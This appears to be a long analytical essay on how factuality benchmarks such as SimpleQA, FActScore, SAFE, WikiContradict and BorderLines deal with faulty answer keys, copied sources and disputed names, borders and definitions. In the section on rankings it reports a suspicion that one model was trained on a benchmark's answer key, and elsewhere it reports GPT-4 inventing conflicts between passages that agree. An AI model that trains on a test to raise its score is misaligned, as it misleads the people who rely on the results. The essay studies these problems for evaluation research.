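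The rates seem to vary by subject, but the published figures are hard to interpret. Semnani and colleagues give 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. Even the mathematics figure, which they present as low, is well above the overall 3.3%, so these can hardly be shares of confirmed contradictions. In an appendix, they call them "potentially inconsistent claims". The ranking may be right, since history articles contain many dates and mathematics articles contain few, but the figures don't show that a sixth of Wikipedia's history content is contradictory.

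Contradictions also get into benchmarks built on Wikipedia. AmbigQA reworded its questions so that each would have one answer, but Semnani and colleagues turned the questions and answers into statements and found that 4.0% of them (plus or minus 1.1 points) conflicted with something else in the same copy of Wikipedia.

The share was higher in FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims that people labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. In it, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) of the claims labelled "supported" also had evidence against them. This may be because FEVEROUS claims often combine several facts. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, a claim with two independent facts has about a 6.5% chance of containing a contradicted fact.

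One FEVEROUS example concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492 who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Wikipedia's table of the dukes dates the title to 1492, so an editor may have entered his birth year by mistake. An annotator checking a claim that gives 1515 would label it "supported" after opening an article with the right date, but "refuted" after opening the table. Either label follows the instructions, because people who build fact-checking datasets normally assume that Wikipedia is consistent, and annotators can stop once they find one good piece of evidence. Whether a model gains or loses a point then depends on which page the annotator opened first.

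Checking Wikipedia again would catch some of these cases, but the search is slow, and OpenAI's trainers had no system like CLAIRE to help them. When Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced Wikipedia editors to find contradictions in articles known to contain several, the editors found 65% more per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

### FActScore and SAFE

The choice of source matters even more for long answers, which can contain dozens of claims. Nobody can write a reference answer for each in advance, so a program looks up the claims after the model has responded. Sewon Min, the first author of AmbigQA, and another group of colleagues introduced an influential method, FActScore, in 2023. It grades biographies written by language models:

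1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support each fact.
4. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

ChatGPT scored 58% in the original tests, in which people did the checking. The score treats a fact missing from Wikipedia the same as one Wikipedia contradicts. A biography of a painter loses credit for mentioning a real exhibition if the painter's article omits it, and would also lose credit for being right where the article is wrong. If a biography of Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 34, a check against the Niemeyer article would mark the age as unsupported.

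SAFE, which a team from Google DeepMind and Stanford published in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and discards those irrelevant to the question. It sends several search queries about each remaining fact, then decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with 72% of the human labels for about 16,000 facts from the FActScore project. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements with full access to the internet and found that SAFE was right in 76 of them.

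Some of SAFE's advantage must come from having more to read, so it doesn't necessarily reason better than people. The human annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the people who judged the disagreements could use the whole web. Using the web also meant that SAFE's designers gave up control over the source, because Google's ranking determines which pages the model sees for each fact.

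*LLMpedia* (2026) shows how much the score can depend on the choice of source. It checked Grokipedia and LLMpedia articles on the subjects of Wikipedia's 1,000 most-edited pages, first against Wikipedia and then against the web. A language model wrote the LLMpedia articles from what it had learned in training.

| Articles | Checked against | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
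| LLMpedia | The web | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Grokipedia | The web | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

LLMpedia's share of true claims fell by almost ten points when the source used to check the same articles changed from Wikipedia to the web, and its lead over Grokipedia shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9. The share of false claims hardly changed, so the two sources rarely led to opposite verdicts overall. The main difference was that more claims remained undecided with the web. This is odd, given how much more the web contains, and it probably happened because the search returned the wrong passages.

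*LLMpedia* therefore improves on FActScore by separating "false" claims from "unverifiable" ones, where FActScore would have reported only the share of true claims. The results also count against Grokipedia as a source. Its wording is closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's is, but its share of false claims is more than twice LLMpedia's, so copying an encyclopedia's phrasing evidently doesn't preserve its accuracy.

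### Sources dropped for other reasons

Designers also remove sources for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each recognise settings in this file that let publishers keep their pages out of AI training. When Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they removed every question with links to publishers that had adopted such settings, which cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They removed far fewer when they later searched for ambiguous questions and conflicting sources.

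Respecting publishers' wishes is reasonable and makes the test somewhat fairer. Many SimpleQA questions are so obscure that only a few websites contain the answer, and a company that obeys publishers' crawler settings can't train its models on those pages. Removing the 809 questions barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, from 54.4% to 55.0%, so they were about as hard for it as the rest. But the filter probably raised Wikipedia's share of the remaining links, because many newspapers block AI companies' crawlers while Wikipedia generally allows them.

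After this step, Haas and colleagues checked the quality of the sources by counting the most frequent domains among the remaining links. They found "a strong prevalence of established encyclopedias", which they took as a sign that the benchmark relies on "credible and varied sources". The count shows that the answers don't come mainly from obscure blogs, but it can't show that the encyclopedias are accurate. It measures how often OpenAI's trainers linked to them, and the trainers may have just clicked on the first search result. It is also unclear how a strong prevalence of one type of source shows that the sources are varied.

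A stronger check would compare a sample of the answers with the documents behind the encyclopedia articles, such as the RIAA's database for *Cry Pretty* or a civil register for Racim. That would take much longer than counting domains, and for some of SimpleQA's more obscure questions the original document may not be online.

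## What to do when sources disagree

Two reputable websites, history.com and Wikipedia, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so an answer key based on one contradicts the other. Wei and colleagues found this conflict when they audited SimpleQA by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of its questions. They found 28 faults in the questions or the answer key.

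Better wording would fix some of the 28 questions. For example, a designer can ask for the driving distance between two cities, or ask when the fair in Vancouver first showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce. The Nixon question is harder to fix because the websites disagree about a single event.

### How many reference answers are faulty

Twenty-eight faults in 1,000 questions is 2.8%, which Wei and colleagues round to 3%. At that rate, the whole benchmark of 4,326 questions would contain about 120 faulty ones. Because the audit covered only a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.0%, or from roughly 85 to 175 questions.

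The true number is probably higher than 120, because the audit could catch a fault only if the third trainer's answer differed from the key. If a question has two equally good answers and the trainer picks one at random, the audit misses the fault half the time. If all 28 faults were of this kind, the sample would have contained about 56 faults.

Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions from their set of 1,218, which is already more than the roughly 130 that OpenAI's 3% estimate predicts for all 4,326. That estimate looks low, even if Haas and colleagues were stricter than OpenAI and had harder questions.

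### Whether the faults change rankings

Faulty reference answers limit the score of a model that always answers correctly. If 2.8% of the reference answers are wrong, the model scores 97.2%. If those questions instead have two correct answers and the model gives the reference answer half the time, it scores 98.6%.

Some systems have reached the limit set by errors in the answer key. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 97.1% on the original SimpleQA, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The average across 44 models is 37.8%, so the top score almost certainly comes from a version with a search engine. At that level, most of the answers still marked wrong could be due to errors in the key, and a better model might not score any higher. A model that searches can even gain points from these errors, since it may find the same mistaken page as the trainers.

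Models that answer from memory are still well below the limit. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a model page from April 2026, compares several models on SimpleQA Verified:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% |

The companies have released newer models since then, but the gaps between these models' scores show how much faulty answers could matter. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by only nine questions in 1,000. Suppose that 30 questions in the cleaned benchmark still have two good answers, and that each model gives the answer stored in the benchmark half the time. Luck on those 30 would give a particular model a nine-question lead only about 1% of the time. The choice of questions matters more, because a score near 46% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3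 points.

How often a model attempts an answer matters even more. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of all questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3%, but Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions. The two models were almost equally accurate on the questions each attempted, at 54.1% and 55.9%.

Faulty answers in the answer key would affect rankings more if they consistently favoured one model. Wikipedia is one of the sources for most SimpleQA questions, so a model that has learned Wikipedia's version of a contested date probably has an advantage. A model trained on the answer key has an even larger advantage, because it can repeat the key's mistakes. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on SimpleQA Verified. Known errors in a key could help test such suspicions, since a model is unlikely to repeat a wrong date unless it has seen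 the key or a web page with the same error.

### Five policies

Before choosing a policy, a designer can look for a source with authority over the fact. For example, the Navy set Nixon's retirement date, so its personnel record would probably settle the question. The designer can also check whether one page is out of date. If neither step helps, the designer has five main options.

Suppose that two websites give date A for Nixon's retirement and a third gives date B, and that the designer considers the third website the most reliable. The grades would work out roughly as follows, with the hedging rule from SimpleQA Verified for the two policies that store a single date:

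| Policy | Response: "A" | Response: "B" | Response: "Sources differ between A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | No grade | No grade | No grade |
| Take the majority | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Rank the sources | Incorrect | Correct | Not attempted |
| Accept both answers | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Require a report of the conflict | Partially correct | Partially correct | Correct |

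One option is to drop the question, as Haas and colleagues mostly did. Then nobody has to decide which source to believe, and no model loses a point for giving a true answer. But designers can drop only the conflicts they notice, and a fact with a single source has no conflict to notice. The policy therefore tends to remove well-documented facts, such as those covered in ten biographies of Nixon, and keep those that rest on one source, such as the only web page about an obscure painter. The benchmark also doesn't test how a model handles conflicting sources, which is a routine task for any model with a search engine.

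**Taking the majority answer** is easy to automate and works well when the sources are independent. Suppose only two dates are possible and each of three websites has a 90% chance of giving the right one. If they did their research separately, the majority is right 97% of the time. If two of them copied the same encyclopedia, those two always agree and form the majority, so the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as the encyclopedia alone.

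SimpleQA's requirement of two website domains has the same weakness, as the links for David Sweet's birth date showed. Copying is hard to detect when the copied fact is true, because careful independent researchers would agree on it too. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying. If two websites contain the same odd misprint, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

A designer might rank the sources in advance, placing a civil register above an encyclopedia and an encyclopedia above a newspaper. A mistake then carries no more weight when ten sources copy it than when one source makes it, and anyone can read the ranking and object to it. FACTS Parametric uses a simple version of this approach by requiring support from Wikipedia.

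A fixed ranking of source types can be wrong in particular cases. A 1951 experiment, cited in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), found that Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A rule that newspapers outrank individuals would have favoured *Pravda*. The ranking's designer can add exceptions for expertise, but then has to decide who counts as an expert.

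**A grader can accept several answers or a range.** This is clearly right when several answers are true, as with the two years in which the fair showed Lennon's car. It's also fair to a model that happened to learn one of two reputable versions. But Nixon retired only once, so an answer key that accepts both dates contains at least one false answer. Each extra answer also makes a lucky guess more likely.

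**A grader can require the response to report the conflict.** This comes closest to what a careful librarian would do, and a user who needs Nixon's date for a book would want to know that the sources differ. SimpleQA gives such a response no credit. Wei and colleagues count a response as incorrect if it names two goalscorers when the question asks for one and only one of them scored. SimpleQA Verified is more lenient and marks a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. That rule stops models from earning points by listing guesses, but it gives a well-informed report of a conflict the same grade as "I don't know".

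### How SimpleQA Verified handled conflicts

Haas and colleagues used several of these policies in turn. They started with 1,218 questions and looked for sources that disagreed, using the links from the original dataset and a group of language models with search tools.

They removed questions with non-numeric answers if the questions were clearly ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers, unless they could correct the reference answer and its links. This left 1,117 questions. For numeric answers, they had a language model check whether every source was within 5% of the reference answer, and removed questions that failed, which left 1,073. They then rewrote numeric reference answers to include a range of acceptable values.

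They give Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each stage. The model answered nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its percentage of correct answers, and multiplying it by the number of questions gives a rough count:

| Stage | Questions | F-score | Correct answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,218 | 54.0% | 658 |
| Non-numeric conflicts removed | 1,117 | 56.1% | 627 |
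| Numeric conflicts removed | 1,073 | 56.5% | 606 |
| Ranges added | 1,073 | 58.4% | 627 |

The score rose by 4.4 points with no change to the model. A 4-point difference between two companies' reported scores could therefore come entirely from how they prepared the questions and the answer key.

Removing 101 non-numeric questions raised Gemini's score because it had matched the key on only about 31% of them, compared with 54% of the whole set. When Haas and colleagues removed 44 numeric questions, the score barely changed, because Gemini had matched the key on nearly half of them. Adding the ranges also raised the score, by turning about 21 incorrect answers into correct ones.

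The rise doesn't prove that the removed reference answers were wrong. Removing any group of questions on which a model does badly raises its score, and sources probably conflict most often on obscure subjects, which are hard anyway. The way conflicts were found may also have raised the score. If a Gemini model helped search for them, questions on which Gemini disagreed with the key were more likely to be reviewed. Haas and colleagues give stage-by-stage scores only for Gemini, and the same scores for other companies' models would help show whether this happened.

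They then removed 73 questions that a group of leading models all answered correctly, to leave room for future improvement. This lowered Gemini's score to 55.6%, almost the same as its 55.1% on the original SimpleQA. Someone who compared only these two scores might conclude that the cleaning had made no difference.

Some models changed places between the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 led o4-mini by about 23.1% to 20.5% on the original SimpleQA but trailed it by 18.7% to 23.4% on SimpleQA Verified. Corrections to the answer key may explain part of this. But Haas and colleagues also repeatedly favoured questions that three older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had answered incorrectly. If Claude Sonnet 4, its successor, has similar gaps in its knowledge, this selection would have lowered its score in particular.

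### The longitude of Lilongwe

Accepting a range of answers works well when a question has no exact answer. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. It gives 33.7738 as the reference answer and accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, a range almost 5 kilometres wide at that latitude. A city covers many square kilometres, so one source can give the longitude of its centre and another that of an official building, and both can be right.

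The 5% rule for detecting conflicts works badly for coordinates. Five percent of Lilongwe's longitude is about 1.7 degrees, or 180 kilometres, so a source that put the city in Mozambique would have counted as agreeing. For a town just east of Greenwich, where longitude is near zero, a difference of a few hundred metres would count as a conflict under the same rule.

The margins for grading depend mainly on the size of the number. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric answers into four groups:

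- 89 require an exact match, mostly because they are counts of 50 or less.
- 84 have a margin of about 1%, generally because they are between 51 and 10,000.
- 12 have a margin of about 5%, generally because they are above 10,000.
- 16 have no range, because they are codes or other numbers that don't measure a quantity, or are plainly errors.

Small counts require an exact match, so a question can pass the conflict check even when two sources give answers that would be graded differently. One question asks how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra University in the 2017–18 season, and the reference answer is 25. If another website gave 26, the 4% difference would be small enough to pass the conflict check, but the autograder would mark 26 as incorrect.

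For larger numbers, the ranges also allow errors unrelated to conflicting sources. One question asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the autograder accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that gave 2,111,532 received credit under the new rule. That seems fair for a figure so close, but a model that was wrong by 100,000 would get the same credit. The 1.9-point rise from adding ranges therefore reflects tolerance for both differences between sources and imperfect memory.

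### Testing whether models report a conflict

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a response has to report a conflict. It started from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had already marked with warning tags, which they can attach to an article that contradicts itself or another article. The researchers checked 261 of these tags and judged only 130 valid. From those they wrote 253 test items, each with a question, two contradictory passages and the answer that each passage supports.

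About two thirds of the contradictions are explicit. For example, one passage says that three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another says that two do. The rest require some reasoning to detect. In one case, a passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, and another says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people on board died, which implies a different number, 764.

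When two passages give conflicting answers, a response counts as correct only if it gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and prefers neither. A response with just one of the answers is partially correct. The researchers gave five models both passages for each of 48 items and graded the responses by hand. The models were correct on 2% to 10% of the items. In most other cases they gave one passage's answer and ignored the other.

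An instruction to take conflicting information into account helped some models much more than others. Llama 3 70B, the best of the five, rose from 10.4% to 43.8%, while GPT-4 rose only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Llama 3 improved mainly on explicit contradictions, reaching 60% on those and 18% on contradictions that require reasoning. The samples were small and the models date from 2024. Current models reason far better, so these percentages are a poor guide to their performance.

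A designer who rewards reports of conflict also needs to include questions without one and penalise false alarms, because models can report conflicts that don't exist. In a further experiment, Hou and colleagues asked the models directly whether two passages contradicted each other. GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the edited pairs as consistent and made up conflicts for the rest.

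The ban on preferring either answer is also debatable. Hou and colleagues assume that two passages from Wikipedia are equally trustworthy, but often one is plainly wrong. If a model is asked for Lúcio Costa's age in 1936, the best response would mention both 29 and 34 and explain that 34 is right. Under *WikiContradict*'s rules, that response would be only partially correct because it prefers one answer.

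Such responses are also harder to grade than a name or a date. Two people graded each response, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 depending on the type of prompt. The researchers also discarded 7 of their original 55 items because the contradictions were unclear.

### When a language model chooses the source

Language models now do some of the trainers' work, such as drafting answers and searching for conflicts between sources. If such a model tends to favor one type of source, it applies a ranking that no designer wrote down.

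Schuster and colleagues measured this tendency in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. For each test they wrote two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked the model which version was right. They ran 7,440 such pairs, each in both orders because models often favour an option because of its position.

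They first recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A when neither table named a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the probability again. The preference for A's source is the difference:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources).

If the probability of A rises from 50% to 65% when a government agency supplies A and a newspaper supplies B, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

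The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings of the four types was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

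This ranking is reasonable for many of the questions in the test. The invented agencies had names such as the "Civil Registry" of a town, and a civil registry is usually a good source for a person's date of birth. Schuster and colleagues warn that no ranking is right in every context, because interest groups can capture institutions and some individuals know more than the official record contains.

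The results on repetition are more worrying, because they resemble the problem of websites that copy one another. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far each changed the models' preferences, on average:

| Evidence for the social media version | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a separate copy of the table for each | 33.9 points |
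| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

Adding a second user had little effect unless the table also appeared twice. Showing one user's table twice added no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as showing a separate table from another user. When the table appeared twice, whether from one user or two, all 13 models came to favour the social media version over the government's. A model that reads five search results copied from one encyclopedia might therefore treat them much like five independent confirmations.

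Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider the sources' credibility. In a test that set a government agency's table against one with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept most of its preference for the agency's table, at 21.5 points compared with 29.6 before.

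These experiments are simpler than real research. The models had to answer without first working through the evidence, and both versions were equally plausible. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the two versions, although they had no good reason to prefer either table. A newer model that can reason and open further pages might do better.

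*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used real publishers and tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, the models saw pairs of research papers or news stories with the same content under different publishers' names, and chose the better one.

The models ranked sources differently depending on the subject. They chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in medicine, but only 19% of the time in computer vision. That is sensible, but the models could also fail to recognise a source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its social media handle, @apfactcheck.

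Khan and colleagues then tested the models on 3,855 real news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. For each event, the models chose one of three articles. In some runs they saw no publishers' names, in others they saw the real names, and in others they saw names that the researchers had swapped between articles.

Showing the publishers' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist publishers, and would choose a right-leaning article if it carried one of those publishers' names. Smaller models reacted less to the names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes made the preference stronger.

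These results are about choosing an article, not choosing between two dates, so they don't show how often a publisher's name would lead a model to the wrong fact. A publisher's reputation is also legitimate evidence of quality. But if a model gives more weight to the name than the text, it may accept a reputable newspaper's error over a correct account elsewhere, or trust a website that imitates a well-known one.

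Specific instructions may work better than telling a model to be fair. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between sellers on Amazon. When they told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritize price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. A designer who wants a model to consult the Navy's records before an encyclopedia should probably say so in the prompt, where other people can read the instruction and disagree with it.

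## Disputed names, borders and definitions

Further research may not settle a disputed question, because there is no source that all sides accept. By contrast, the Navy's personnel record would probably settle when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, because nobody has a reason to reject it.

Parties can disagree about who has the standing to decide a name, border or definition. An example is the question "What is the body of water between Florida and Mexico called?" In 2025, the US government adopted a new name and the Mexican government rejected it. The reference answer could be one government's name, either name, or a statement of who uses which name.

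People can also disagree about what a word covers. Those who bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in June 2025 looked at the same photographs and reached opposite conclusions. A reference answer could define "suit" and then give a "yes" or "no", or it could record what newspapers called the outfit.

Other disputes are about how much evidence is enough. A few small studies have looked for a link between cracking your knuckles and arthritis, and found none. One reader will take that as a "no", while another will conclude that nobody has checked properly. Both could accept "studies have found no link" as a reference answer, because it describes the evidence without judging whether there is enough of it.

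### The Gulf of Mexico

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Federal place names usually change after someone petitions the US Board on Geographic Names, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2025). This time the president gave the Interior Department 30 days to make the change.

US agencies adopted the gulf's new name on different days. The Interior Department (2025) announced on January 24 that the gulf "will now officially be known as the Gulf of America". The Geographic Names Information System, the official database of US place names, had the new name by February 10. The separate US database for foreign places changed on February 11, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA implements renaming of Gulf of America in GNS* (2025). On February 1, a trainer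 could have cited the Interior Department for the new name or an official US database for the old one.

Google says it has a "longstanding practice" of applying name changes once they appear in "official government sources", according to DW's *Gulf of America* (2025). When official names differ between countries, Google shows users in each country their own official name and shows everyone else both. From February 10, Google Maps therefore showed "Gulf of America" in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" in Mexico and "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)" elsewhere. Under this rule, users in Cuba, which also has a coast on the gulf, would see both names.

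A benchmark designer who adopts the rule "use the official source" still has to decide whose official source, because the US database supports "Gulf of America" and the Mexican government supports "Gulf of Mexico". NPR's *Who will call it the Gulf of America?* reports that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that a country can rename the sea only within 12 nautical miles of its coast. She cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the United States never ratified it, so even the treaty that might decide who has standing is not a source that both sides accept.

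The designer could instead ask what people call the gulf. The US database is authoritative for the name that federal agencies must use, but not for what everybody else says. The Associated Press planned to keep the old name. David Rain, a geographer at George Washington University, told NPR that whether people use the new one "will depend on how you feel about Trump". A designer who relies on common usage doesn't have to choose which government to follow, but still has to choose whose usage to count, and in which language.

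A test of a chatbot for US federal employees could sensibly follow the federal database and use "Gulf of America", and a test for Mexican schools could use Mexico's name, "Gulf of Mexico". A benchmark for a worldwide product has no obvious authority to follow. If its key contains only "Gulf of America", an autograder will probably mark "Gulf of Mexico" as incorrect, although most of the world's users would expect that answer.

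If graders follow official sources, a government can also change the answer. In 2026 Trump ordered a new name for Lake Ontario, which lies on the border with Canada. GlobalMedia's *Casa Blanca celebra cambio del Lago Ontario a "Lago América"* reports that Google Maps then began showing it to US users as "Lake America". *Trump pidió rebautizar el Atlántico como “Océano Trump”; Google se negó* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Trump said he had also asked Google Maps to rename the Atlantic after him, but it hadn't done so.

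Google evidently hasn't treated all of Russia's territorial claims in the same way. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Google Maps showed the peninsula as Russian to users in Russia, as Ukrainian to users in Ukraine, and behind a dashed line to everyone else. Russia declared in 2022 that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, but DW found that Google Maps still showed those as Ukrainian in January 2025, even to a user in Russia.

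### BorderLines

In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built BorderLines, a benchmark covering 251 territories from an English Wikipedia list of territorial disputes. They kept only current disputes over land between at least two countries, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, such as whether Ceuta, a city on the coast of North Africa, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They machine-translated each question into the main languages of the countries that claim the territory, which gave 726 questions in 49 languages, including the English versions.

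The reference answer is the territory's "controller", the country with authority over it according to the Wikipedia list. The list gives exactly one controller for 161 of the territories. The other 90 have no reference answer, so the researchers could measure only whether a model gave the same answer about them in every language.

To measure what they call geopolitical bias, Li and colleagues compared how often a model agreed with the key in the controller's language (*C*) and in the other claimants' languages (*N*):

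bias = (*C* − *N*) / *N*.

A model that always named the same country, whatever the language, would score zero. One that sided with whoever was asking would have a high *C* and a low *N*. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, matched the key on 79.5% of the questions in English. Its bias depended heavily on the instructions it received:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Agreement in controller's language | Agreement in other claimants' languages | Bias |
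|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the bias, mainly because GPT-4 named the controller more often when asked in a rival's language. But its consistency on the territories without a reference answer fell from 65.6% to 56.3%. These results are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

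The choice of key matters more for grading. The questions ask which country a place is "a territory of", which many readers would take to mean rightful ownership, but the key records which country controls the place. The two often differ. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, but most countries consider it part of Ukraine. Israel controls the Golan Heights, which most countries consider part of Syria. A model that answered "Ukraine" about Crimea in every language would be consistent, but its answer would never match a key based on control.

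GPT-4's longer responses about Crimea were better than its scores reflected, because the scoring program extracted only the name of the chosen country. With the basic instruction, GPT-4 named Russia when asked in Russian but added that other countries recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian. When asked in Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and mentioned that the annexation was illegal.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these territories have "no ground-truth" and call their measure a "concurrence score" instead of accuracy. But they also use agreement with the key to measure "factual recall", and describe models that agree more often as more knowledgeable. A reader who sees only those terms could easily mistake the English Wikipedia list for a ruling on which country owns each territory.

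Later studies handled this differently. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages before they answered and measured how the passages changed their responses. It did not say which response was best: "we do not make a judgment call". *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had models weigh competing arguments, and counted this as an improvement partly because their answers matched the controller more often.

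Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, replaced the Wikipedia passages with news from state media, meaning outlets that governments own, run or strongly influence. These can describe the same event in incompatible ways. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one that Russia "annexed" it. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, in several combinations of language and source. They counted how often reading the articles changed agreement with the BorderLines key:

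| Models read | Agreement rose | Little change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 of 8 settings | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 2 of 16 settings | 6 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that state media make the answers less factual. That may be true, since many of these outlets exist to promote a government's position. But the answer key comes from Wikipedia, which gives a model that reads Wikipedia an advantage. An answer key from Russia's foreign ministry would probably have favoured Russian state media.

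Their results on consistency depend less on the key. When models read only articles from the country whose language the question was in, their answers diverged more between languages than when they read articles from all the claimants. For two of the four models, the bias score rose above 100% when the single country's articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Reading articles from all the claimants made every model more consistent but gave the lowest agreement with the Wikipedia key, so a designer who wants both has to decide which matters more.

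The pattern extends beyond territory. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' responses about Russia and Ukraine across languages. Responses leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries where public opinion of Russia is more favourable (a correlation of about 0.58) and less so where governments send more aid to Ukraine (about −0.7). These correlations between countries don't show what caused the differences, but they suggest that a benchmark in one language can miss much of the variation in a model's responses to users on a disputed matter.

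### Zelenskyy's suit

A dispute over a word can be just as hard to settle. In 2025, Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting website, ran a market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion, so the answer was uncertain. Polymarket had specified in the market's rules that the source would be a "consensus of credible reporting".

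On June 24, Zelenskyy came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers, without a tie. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reports that most outlets covering his appearance wrote that he wore a suit.

People who had bet on "Yes" argued that this settled the matter. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the community that votes on such disputes, said the test under the rules was "if the media believes it is a suit", not whether bettors believed it was. The outfit also met an ordinary definition of a suit, since it had a jacket, shirt and trousers.

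The other side pointed out that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket. They also argued that the answer should be consistent with an earlier market, in which a similar outfit Zelenskyy wore in May was ruled not to be a suit.

Each argument has some force. Judges should usually treat like cases alike, and people who bet after the May ruling could reasonably rely on it. But the June market's rules based the answer on reporting. If fewer outlets had called the outfit a suit in May than in June, "No" in May and "Yes" in June could both be correct, even for the same clothes.

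Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to UMA, a separate project whose token holders vote on what happened. The Zelenskyy suit market first resolved to "Yes", but after further disputes the final result was "No", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. By then people had traded $242 million on the question, but that total counts every trade, so the amount at stake at the end was smaller.

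UMA's voters cast secret ballots, and those in the minority pay a penalty. The penalty discourages voting for obvious falsehoods, but when the answer is unclear, it also gives each voter a reason to predict how the others will vote, and the May ruling made "No" easy to predict.

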